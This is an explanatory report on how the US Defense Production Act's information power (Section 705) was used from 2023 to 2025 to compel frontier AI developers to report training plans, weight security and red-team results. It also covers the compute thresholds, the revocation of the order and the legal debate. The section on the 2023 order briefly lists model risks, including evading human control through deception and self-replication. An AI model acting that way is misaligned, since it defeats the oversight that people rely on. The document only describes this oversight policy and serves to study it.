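# The Defense Production Act and compelled reporting by AI companies

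## What the Defense Production Act is and how its information power works

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the President direct private industry for the national defense. Congress passed it in response to the Korean War and has renewed it more than fifty times since. It is best known for letting the government require companies to fill its orders first, a power that drew wide attention during the COVID-19 pandemic. Section 705 of the Act also lets the government demand information, and from 2023 to 2025 the federal government used it to require the developers of the most capable AI models to report on their work. Whether a law about war production can make private technology firms report to the government depends mostly on a few sentences of statutory text and on how widely Congress has defined "national defense".

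### Origin and structure

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the DPA to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which let the President direct much of American industry during the Second World War. The 1942 Act already let the President obtain the information, records and reports needed to enforce it. Most of this authority lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, President Truman asked Congress for new powers over defense production, and the DPA became law on September 8.

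The original 1950 Act was much broader than the present one. Its seven titles let the President requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953 and repealed them in 2009. The 1950 bill went to the House and Senate banking committees because it dealt so heavily with prices and credit, and those committees' successors still have jurisdiction over the Act.

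Titles I, III and VII remain. Under Title I, the President can require a company to accept a defense contract and perform it ahead of its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The Defense Department uses the first power on about 300,000 contracts a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Title III lets the government make loans and purchases, guarantee loans, and install equipment in private plants. Title VII contains the general provisions, including the Act's definitions, the legal basis for reviewing foreign takeovers of American companies, and section 705. Officials need to know what industry makes and could make to use the other two titles sensibly, and section 705 lets them collect that information.

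### Section 705, clause by clause

The current text of the information power is at 50 U.S.C. 4555, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Its first sentence allows the President to obtain information from "any person", to require that person to file reports and keep records, to inspect books, premises and property, and to take sworn testimony.

The phrase "any person" is broad. Elsewhere in Title VII, Congress defined a person to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, "any other organized group of persons", and state and local governments. The definition doesn't require a defense contract, so it includes an AI developer that has never sold anything to the military.

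The Act also lets the President choose how to obtain information, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A subpoena goes to a named recipient, while a regulation can bind a whole class of companies. The word "otherwise" leaves room for letters and questionnaires, which the government has mostly used.

The section limits this power to information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the Act and the regulations and orders under it. An official who plans to put priority ratings on orders for a certain chip needs to know who makes the chip and how many they can produce. The connection is harder to draw when the government has no plan to buy, prioritize or subsidize a product and only wants to know what the product can do. But "appropriate" is a loose word, and "in his discretion" makes it looser. Baker read the section as clear and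 strong, and thought the government could use it to collect information on AI research and even to forecast breakthroughs. In the same brief, Baker predicted a fight if officials tried this on commercial AI and social media companies, many of which have never been part of the defense industry.

Congress added the second sentence in 2003. It confirms that the President's authority "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can support the national defense. The Commerce Department had been running compulsory studies of this kind since the mid-1980s, so the amendment gave an existing practice clearer legal authority. Supporters of compelled AI reporting can argue that "includes" implies industry studies are one use of the power among others. Opponents can argue that the only use Congress named concerns what industry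 can supply, and that a report on whether a product is dangerous is a different sort of document.

A third sentence requires the President to issue regulations that set two conditions on every inquiry: "competent authority" must first define its scope and purpose, and there must be assurance that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. Both checks happen inside the executive branch. Unlike a search warrant, a demand does not need a judge's approval in advance.

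If a person defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt. Section 706 of the Act also lets the government seek an injunction or compliance order against anyone who is violating the Act or is about to, and on a proper showing the court "shall" grant relief. In either proceeding, a company could argue that the demand goes beyond what Congress authorized.

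Anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705 requires also commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. In 1992 Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000. The fine is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the pressure to answer must come from the prison term, which applies to individuals, and from contempt, for which section 705 sets no maximum penalty. Baker recounts that President George H. W. Bush, when he signed the 1992 renewal, warned that in peacetime section 705 would intrude inappropriately on the people who own and work in American businesses.

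The information companies supply is confidential if the President deems it so or if the person supplying it requests confidential treatment. Nobody may then publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company officer who willfully refuses to answer. The rule seems to do little to stop agencies from sharing the information with each other. In its survey forms, the government promises only to keep individual answers from any "non-government entity".

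The section also usually lets a person keep original records where they are by supplying certified copies. Anyone under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony, a right Congress added in 1952. Until Congress struck the clause in 1970, the section gave immunity from prosecution to individuals who had to testify after invoking their privilege against self-incrimination.

### What counts as national defense

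Industry studies under section 705 must concern support for the "national defense", and the government can use the Act's other main powers only for that purpose. Congress has expanded the Act's definition of the term over time to include many nonmilitary activities.

In 1950, the act defined national defense as the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, and any other department "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". The current definition, which Neenan and Nicastro call a substantial expansion, lists subjects rather than agencies. It covers military and energy production and construction, military aid to foreign countries and help with their critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". It also includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness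 under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law. Homeland security and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations are the newest items, added in 2009.

Officials have used Title I for purposes outside the everyday meaning of "defense," which no longer governs. Neenan and Nicastro list disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017 and at least 73 uses for the pandemic response between March 2020 and September 2021.

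The list does not mention artificial intelligence. To cover an AI company, the government has to argue that the company's work falls under a listed subject or is "directly related" to one. The most plausible subjects are military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Much of the later legal argument is about how close a connection the word "directly" requires.

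Two other provisions support a broad reading of the government's powers. The Act defines the domestic industrial base to include sources that "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services for national defense, so a company can belong to it even if it has never sold anything to the government. In the Act's opening findings, which appear in section 4502 of the U.S. Code, Congress declared that much of the capacity the government relies on for military production depends on the overall competitiveness of American industry, including its research and development. The accompanying statement of policy directs agencies responsible for defense purchasing to assess the industrial base "continuously", in peacetime as well as in emergencies. Findings and policy statements do not normally create powers, but these make it hard to argue that Congress cared only about weapons makers or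 only about wartime.

### From the President to the Bureau of Industry and Security

Section 705 gives its information power to the President. President Obama delegated that power in *Executive Order 13603*, which he signed on March 16, 2012. Section 104 of the order makes the Secretary of Commerce responsible for industry analyses that assess the industrial base's capabilities to support the national defense, and for recommending ways to make particular industries more competitive. Section 802 delegates the President's general Title VII powers to the head of each agency for carrying out its assigned functions, and allows agency heads to delegate them further. At Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, does this work. The Secretary delegated the President's authority to lift confidentiality to the Under Secretary who heads BIS.

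Before anyone uses the priority or allocation powers in Title I, the order requires the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security to determine in writing that the program in question promotes the national defense. The order doesn't require this determination for an industry study.

It is not clear that Commerce can use the subpoena power for industry studies. Section 802 of the order delegates that power "with respect to" Parts II and III of the order, its section 702 and the Treasury's role in reviewing foreign investment. It does not mention Part I, which assigns industry studies to Commerce. BIS has nonetheless written into its regulations that it may subpoena companies that ignore a survey. It has a reasonable defense, because the order introduces the list with the words "shall include", which usually signal examples, and Commerce also holds priority and allocation powers under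 Part II that a study might serve. The government could also skip the subpoena and seek a compliance order under section 706 of the Act. Still, a company determined to resist would surely raise the objection. President Trump could have resolved the problem in March 2026, but the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) changed only a delegation about energy supplies.

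For about three decades, BIS and its predecessors ran compulsory surveys without published regulations devoted to them. BIS issued such regulations in July 2015 and explained them in the Federal Register (2015), the government's official journal. The proposal had drawn two public comments. One said the Act might be outdated, and BIS replied that this was a matter for Congress. The other was about insurance law.

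The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations in *15 CFR Part 702* turn the two conditions of section 705 into a rule for staff. Before a survey goes out, BIS personnel "of appropriate competence and authority" must establish its scope and purpose, confirm that these fit the Act, and check that the questions do not duplicate adequate data already available to BIS. BIS may therefore ask for information that another agency already holds if it cannot obtain that agency's copy. The Census Bureau, for example, has a great deal of company data but by law cannot release it company by company.

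BIS surveys those it considers likely to have useful information. According to the agency's explanation in the Federal Register, this can include a supplier of raw materials several transactions removed from the finished product. Universities, charities, labor unions and federal agencies can also be surveyed. Every recipient must give a "complete and adequate" answer by the deadline, and totals are not acceptable where the survey asks for specifics. A confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse a recipient from answering, because the duty under the DPA overrides private contracts. BIS may exempt organizations that have no physical presence in the United States, have no connection with the subject, have been in business for less than a year, closed more than a year ago, or would find answering impractical. Requesting an exemption does not suspend the deadline.

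### One survey from request to response

These surveys usually begin with a request from another agency. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, which plans for public health emergencies within the health department, requested a recent survey of drug manufacturing to learn how dependent the country was on fragile supplies of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make a drug work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the study on July 9, 2024, in *BIS To Conduct Assessment Of U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Industrial Base* (2024), and planned to question hundreds of manufacturers, distributors, suppliers and customers.

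Some of the companies that have to answer a BIS survey normally help to write it. BIS sends a draft to government and university experts and to companies in the sector as a "field test", then revises it based on their comments. For an earlier study of microelectronics, the people it consulted included staff of Intel, Micron and the Semiconductor Industry Association, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*.

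The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, before they collect information from the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to apply separately for each survey, which could take a long time. It now holds a "generic clearance", a single approval for a group of similar surveys. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, which BIS filed to renew the clearance in 2025, estimates 28,000 responses a year at an average of 11 hours each, or 308,000 hours. Each survey counts against that total, and the microelectronics study used 1,000 responses and 16,000 hours.

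This arrangement saves time but reduces public scrutiny. The clearance is renewed every three years, after two rounds of public comment lasting 60 and then 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) opened the second round in August 2025. The first had drawn one comment, which BIS judged unrelated to the subject. Individual surveys under the clearance get no notice of their own in the Federal Register. OMB still reviews each questionnaire before it goes out, but the public can formally comment only on the program as a whole, not on a particular set of questions.

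Clearance also matters to recipients, who under the Paperwork Reduction Act can ignore a federal information request without penalty unless it displays a valid OMB control number. The drug survey displayed number 0694-0119, with an expiry date of September 30, 2025, at the top of its first page.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then sends each chosen company a letter signed by BIS management, with a fact sheet and directions to a web page where the company can download the form. On the page for the drug survey, BIS told organizations it had contacted that federal law required them to respond, and invited others to contribute voluntarily. The letter sets the deadline, which was 60 days for the microelectronics survey, according to Hubner's *Got Mail*, a law firm's notice to affected companies. Extensions generally last no more than two weeks.

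The form that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent to the drug industry is an Excel workbook with fifteen numbered sections, which BIS expected to take about 20 hours to complete. Much of it concerns supply, including the location and status of each plant, how much of its capacity was in use in 2023, who supplies the raw materials, and which equipment failures had kept the company from meeting demand. Other questions concern the company's private affairs. Respondents had to name everyone holding 5 percent or more of the parent company's voting rights, give income statement and balance sheet figures for 2020 to 2024, describe their most important research partnerships, and rate their own financial health from 1 to 10. They could also complain about regulation and suggest what the government might do better.

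Manufacturers use the form to report their capacity, dependencies and prospects. It has a section on quality control but no questions about whether a company's products are safe for the public. A different agency regulates drug safety under a separate statute.

A senior company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct, and the company e-mails the workbook to BIS. A willfully false statement is a separate federal crime. BIS returns incomplete workbooks with a new deadline. If a company doesn't respond, BIS can issue a subpoena and then go to court. BIS combines the answers, and for the drug study it promised a public report containing only aggregate figures by the summer of 2026.

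The announcement also promised that the survey was a "one-time collection, not to be repeated", and BIS had told the public in 2015 that its surveys in general were "one-time exercises". BIS has since used the same survey system for one AI collection and proposed another. The 2025 renewal paper lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys BIS conducted under its generic clearance, beside those on drug ingredients, influenza vaccines and older types of computer chip. In September 2024, BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a more ambitious collection, which would amend Part 702 itself to make AI developers report every quarter.

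## The AI reporting requirement, its design, use and repeal

The plan for quarterly reports came from an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), here called the 2023 AI order. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the DPA from companies building the most powerful AI models and from owners of very large computing clusters. The order's stated purpose was to make sure, and to check, that the country would always have "safe, reliable, and effective AI" for uses that included defending the nation and protecting its critical infrastructure.

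The order calls these models "dual-use foundation models". Such a model learns from broad data, mostly by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of raw text or images without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

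### What companies had to report

Developers had to report any "ongoing or planned" training of such a model, along with the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. The requirement applied to any company "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, but the order did not specify what would demonstrate intent.

Companies also had to report who owned a model's weights, who held them and how the company guarded them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the government wanted this information because anyone who copies them can run the model.

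Finally, developers had to hand over the results of red-team testing, meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws or dangerous capabilities, and describe what they had done in response. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance arrived, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers:

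- helping non-state actors develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication, in which a model copies or spreads itself

Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests or to pass them, so a developer that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report. Companies that did test could choose their own methods. Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024) that developers had committed to categories of tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. A reassuring result from one company might have come from a much easier test than a worrying result from another, and officials would have had to work that out from the companies' descriptions of their tests.

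The same article quotes Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The reports could help officials judge whether a model was safe, but section 4.2 gave them no power to stop the release of one they thought unsafe.

Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A cloud company that rented out chips would have to report even if it never trained a model of its own.

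Section 4.2 also called for rules on foreign customers who use American cloud services to train large models. The order based that part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a separate statute that presidents use mainly for sanctions, so it is not relevant to the scope of the DPA.

### The survey of January 26, 2024

The 90 days ran out on January 28, 2024. BIS issued a mandatory survey on Friday, January 26, according to its notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the plan the same day at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* quotes her as saying that companies would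 have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model", together with their safety data.

Raimondo's description was much broader than the order, which required reporting only above a set amount of computation. Even in September 2024, BIS thought this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

Little is public about who received the survey. BIS's notice describes the recipients as companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models", without naming or counting them. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review page lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon among the companies the requirement would affect, but this does not confirm that they received a survey. In July 2024, Holmes filed a public-records request with NIST, *AI disclosures* (2024), for reports from those three companies and from Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. The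 confidentiality rule in section 705 gives the government a strong ground for refusing such requests.

The fullest official account of the companies' answers is one bullet point in a Commerce Department press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The department announced that developers had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed, but it gave no names, numbers or findings.

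If almost no model in use exceeded the threshold, it is unclear which models the red-team results covered. BIS may have chosen survey recipients based on their plans, and those companies may then have sent results for smaller models they already had. One or two unreleased models may also have exceeded the threshold. Either way, the survey seems to have collected information from companies before most of them had a model that clearly triggered the reporting requirement.

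The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called this exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, its September 9, 2024 press release announcing the proposed rule. A single survey could not satisfy the order, because section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis".

### How quarterly reporting would have worked

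BIS published the proposed rule in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, and accepted comments for 30 days. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the survey regulations. In the notice, BIS justified the collection mainly by arguing that defense manufacturers would come to depend on these models.

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons": citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual located in the United States. Those who crossed a threshold, or planned to within six months, had to tell BIS. The six-month window was a firmer test than the order's "intent to develop".

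Notifications were due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each had to cover plans for the following six months. A company that planned to start a training run above the threshold in September 2025 would therefore have had to report it by April 15, five months before the run began.

BIS would then have sent the company questions. The proposed rule set no deadline for sending them, but the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to fix them, and another 14 each time BIS still found gaps. Answers to any clarifying questions would have been due in seven days, though the company could have asked for longer.

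The questions had to cover training, model weights and red-team results, as the order required. They also had to cover "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to national security risks. In its notice, BIS lists this last topic among the things section 4.2 "mandates", but the order's list for developers ends with red-team results and the related safety measures. BIS had added this open-ended category itself. It also wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

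The company would have repeated the cycle each quarter for as long as it had something to report. Companies that had answered the January survey in full would have needed to report only additions and changes.

A company that dropped out of scope would still have had to confirm, in each of the seven quarters after its last notification of relevant activity, that it had nothing to report. If the company in the example reported its finished run in January 2026 and planned no other, its confirmations would have run from April 15, 2026 to October 15, 2027, almost two years after training ended. A new plan to cross the threshold would have restarted the count. The confirmations would have been short emails that let BIS distinguish companies that had stopped the relevant activity from those that had only stopped reporting it.

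BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, compared with the 20 hours BIS expected for its drug-industry workbook. The staff time was trivial for a company that could afford such a training run. The sensitivity of the information was a more serious worry, because a file describing how each leading laboratory guards its weights would be valuable to thieves. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

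BIS planned to collect the answers under its generic clearance for surveys. Like the order, the proposed text did not let BIS stop a training run or delay a release.

### The thresholds in numbers

The order set interim thresholds and required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them and keep the replacements up to date. In its proposal, BIS kept the main interim figures but changed several of the conditions attached to them.

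| | 2023 AI order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations to train the model | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed (theoretical maximum) | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
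| Cluster location | A single data center | No condition |

The move from "model" to "training run" could change what counts toward the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. The model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, above the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the two stages would exceed the threshold only if they counted as one run. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data" and included both kinds of training, which favors adding them together, but the text does not say that separate stages add up.

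BIS also dropped the requirement that a cluster sit in a single data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its machines over several connected buildings. But it raised the minimum network speed, which excluded some clusters that the order covered.

The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals the combined speed of about 50,500 Nvidia H100s, the standard chip for training large models at the time. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's speed at 1,979 teraFLOPS, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

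The datasheet figure, however, assumes that half of the relevant numbers are zeros in a suitable pattern, which lets the H100 skip multiplying by them. Training mostly uses dense arithmetic, without those zeros, and the H100 then runs at half the speed, about 990 teraFLOPS. At that speed, a cluster needs about 101,000 chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order did not specify whether to measure a chip's speed with or without sparsity, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could have read it either way. BIS settled the question in the owner's favor by adding "without sparsity". It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, which it called the industry convention. Neither text specifies the number format, however, and an H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If officials had counted 8-bit operations, the speed without sparsity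 would have been 1,979 teraFLOPS, the same as the 16-bit speed with sparsity, and the threshold would have fallen back to about 50,500 chips.

A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The same cluster would need less than 17 minutes to perform 10²³ operations, the order's lower threshold for biological models.

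These are theoretical minimums, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. If the cluster averaged a third of its peak speed, the 10²⁶ operations would take about 35 days, and a company could complete two such runs between quarterly reports. Reports that covered only past activity would often have arrived after a model was finished, which the six-month forward window was meant to prevent.

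A company could also train a reportable model on a cluster that wasn't itself reportable. About 39,000 H100s running at a third of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Under the proposed rule, the owner of such a cluster would have had to report the training run but not the hardware.

### Computation or capability

The order defined dual-use foundation models by what they can do but based reporting on how much computation went into them. Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The argument for a trigger based on capability is that the government says it is worried about models that help people build weapons or attack computer systems, and computation is only a rough guide to whether a model can do that. A very large model might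 be harmless, while a smaller one might be dangerous because its developers used better methods or data, or trained it on the output of a stronger model. Under the proposed rule, a developer that found an alarming ability in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would not have had to report it to BIS.

Defenders of the computation threshold usually reply that nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. A company plans its chips, power and training time in advance, so months before a run starts it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. Half of the information the government wanted concerned this early stage, including training plans and security. Operations are also easy to count, whereas a capability threshold would require each company to judge whether its own product was dangerous before it had to report, and one that judged too generously would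 never do so. The requirement still covered capability, because companies above the computation threshold had to report their red-team results.

This reply works well for training plans, since a capability trigger could not have produced reports on them. It works less well for finished models that the developer has tested, because alarming results could trigger a report whatever the model's size. The proposal had no such trigger. A rule could use computation as the trigger for plans and test results as the trigger for finished models, but the second trigger would reward companies for not testing unless the rule also required them to test.

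As a partial remedy, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment on the proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended a voluntary way for companies' employees and outside parties to report to BIS. An employee or independent tester could have used it to raise concerns about a model below the threshold.

Keeping the threshold current is the harder problem. Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a threshold meant to track dangerous ability should fall over time. But BIS expected more companies to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and suggested in the Federal Register that updates to the technical conditions "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". That would mean raising the threshold, which would keep the burden on a handful of rich companies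 and let more capable models go unreported. The government could defend a higher threshold if it aimed to follow the few companies at the frontier, but not if it aimed to learn of every model that could help someone build a weapon.

### Revocation and what remained

President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter dated March 17. He had to report it to Congress because the AI order had amended an earlier declaration of a national emergency over cyberattacks, which stayed in force.

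Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, this one about AI. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed his advisers to review all agency actions taken under the 2023 AI order and identify any that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Until those changes were final, they had to offer companies every available exemption.

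Neither order mentions the January 2024 survey or the proposed rule. BIS had already received the survey answers, which section 705 still protects. The proposed rule had never bound anyone, since a proposal has no legal force until an agency issues a final version, and BIS had not done so by the summer of 2026. The eCFR's *Title 15*, part of the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, showed the survey rules ending at section 702.6 as of July 20, 2026. The proposed AI section would have been 702.7.

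Revoking the 2023 AI order ended the instruction to collect AI reports but not the underlying power to collect them, which comes from Section 705, President Obama's delegation to the Commerce Department, and the general survey regulations. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, BIS could send AI developers another survey without a new executive order, though the same legal objections would apply.

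The Trump administration has since turned to a voluntary approach, under an executive order of June 2, 2026. In August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) with BIS, which had run the compulsory survey two years earlier. The group asked for the text of a voluntary framework for disclosure and review of frontier models before release, which an official had described as complete by August 1.

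## The case that the Act authorizes AI reporting

Executive orders mostly instruct government officials. A president who wants to command private companies must find the power to do so in the Constitution or an act of Congress, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *The AI Executive Order*. The 2023 AI order cited the DPA without naming a section. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) judged that it "most likely" relied on Title VII. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reached the same view in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows section 705, which is in Title VII. BIS confirmed this in September 2024, when it quoted section 705 in the notice of its proposed rule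 and explained at length why it thought the section applied.

### The argument from the text

Supporters first point to the breadth of section 705. The phrases "any person" and "in his discretion" leave an AI developer little room to argue that it is exempt or that officials did not need the answer. The 2003 sentence on industry studies gives BIS an express purpose to cite, and the Act's findings on competitiveness let supporters argue that even a question about the commercial AI business relates to defense. BIS relied on all of these provisions in its Federal Register notice.

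The information must still serve the "enforcement or the administration" of the Act, and supporters can make two arguments that it does. They can argue that the Act itself authorizes industry studies, so a study of AI developers helps to administer it even if no purchase or subsidy follows. They can also argue that the reports help officials decide whether to use the Act's stronger powers, such as subsidies under Title III. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) takes a much narrower view of Title VII, as a set of aids to the rest of the Act with a marginal role of its own. The second argument works even on that view, because it treats the reports as an aid.

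In reply to the common criticism that the DPA is an emergency law, Bullock and colleagues argued that section 705 contains no emergency condition. At most, they said, the information must bear on the "national defense" as the Act defines it, and they thought AI easily qualified. In February 2022 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, had already listed "next-generation AI" and safe or secure AI among technologies "potentially significant to U.S. national security". The list is limited evidence that AI meets the Act's definition, since "national security" is not the Act's term and "potentially significant" is a much looser test than the Act's "directly related". But it does show that the government treated AI as a security matter well before the 2023 AI order, so BIS did not invent the connection to justify the reports.

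Bullock and colleagues also answered the complaint that a law about production cannot support questions about safety. They argued that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They pointed to a 2018 BIS study of the supply chain for the C-17, a military transport plane, which included more than ten pages on what manufacturers paid for physical security and cybersecurity. The study is a close precedent for asking an AI developer how it guards its model's weights, but a much weaker one for asking whether the model itself could help a terrorist.

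### BIS's argument from national defense

The Act allows BIS to ask questions for national defense purposes, so BIS had to explain how large AI models relate to defense. In its notice, BIS first described how makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve maneuverability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used it to filter out noise, and cybersecurity firms used it to respond faster to attacks. BIS then predicted that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products further. It went on to make four arguments, about supply, reliability, security and misuse, each supporting a different set of questions.

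The most conventional argument concerns supply. BIS wrote that industries and governments worldwide were building these models into their defenses, so American defense manufacturers would have to use them too to stay competitive. The government, BIS said, had to be ready to make sure manufacturers could get them. It therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to, and what kinds of models were coming. With that information, it could decide whether to stimulate development in general or of a particular type of model.

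This argument requires two premises, that defense manufacturers will need models of this kind and that the government might have to act to secure them. If both hold, BIS can ask about training plans and the ownership of models and computing clusters for much the same reason that it asks drug makers about their plants. The first premise has held up well. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts that by February 2026 the Defense Department had a contract for Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, and the Defense Secretary was threatening to use the DPA to get it on his own terms. It was less obvious in 2024 that the government would need to stimulate development, since companies were already spending heavily on it. Supporters can reply that a survey is how officials learn whether a shortage is coming.

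The need for supply does not justify collecting red-team results, because a report on whether a model gives good advice about pathogens does not help an official learn whether enough companies are training large models.

BIS's case for seeing safety tests rested mainly on reliability. A product that contains one of these models may behave unpredictably, and in military work an accident can kill people. BIS wanted to know how developers tested their models and trained them to respond to different kinds of input, so that it could judge which models the defense industry could use. If manufacturers will put the developers' own general models into equipment, and a developer's tests help predict how the model will behave there, BIS can ask about error rates, odd behavior and training methods. Bullock and colleagues' manufacturing analogy fits well here, because such tests are a form of quality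 control, which the BIS drug survey also covered. But testing whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon does little to show whether it would misread a radar signal.

The security argument also depends on the assumption that the defense industry will use the models. BIS reasoned that hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, so the government could not rely on one without knowing how well its developer protected it. That reasoning supports asking about cybersecurity staff, practices and measures, especially those that protect training, since an attacker who tampers with training could plant a fault that appears much later in a military product. It is a weaker reason to ask how a company stops people from copying its weights, because copying them leaves the original model working as before.

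Theft matters much more to the argument about misuse, which does not depend on any American manufacturer using the models. BIS wrote that the government had to prepare the defense industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models "to develop weapons and other dangerous technologies". It therefore asked developers to report the dangerous capabilities they had found, including their red-team results on the four dangers listed in the 2023 AI order. Officials would use the results to decide whether to invest in the defense industry to counter those capabilities, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

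Here BIS needed a court to accept that preparing for an attack that uses an AI model counts as national defense, and that the results would inform something the government can do under the Act. Past use of the Act supports the second premise. Baker notes that the Biden administration used Title III to finance factories for COVID tests and plants that make rubber for medical gloves. If a developer found that its model made a known pathogen much easier to produce, officials could use the same power to expand the production of treatments before someone misused the model. The Act has no provision for setting safety standards, however, so BIS had a weaker basis for collecting the results to check a developer's safeguards.

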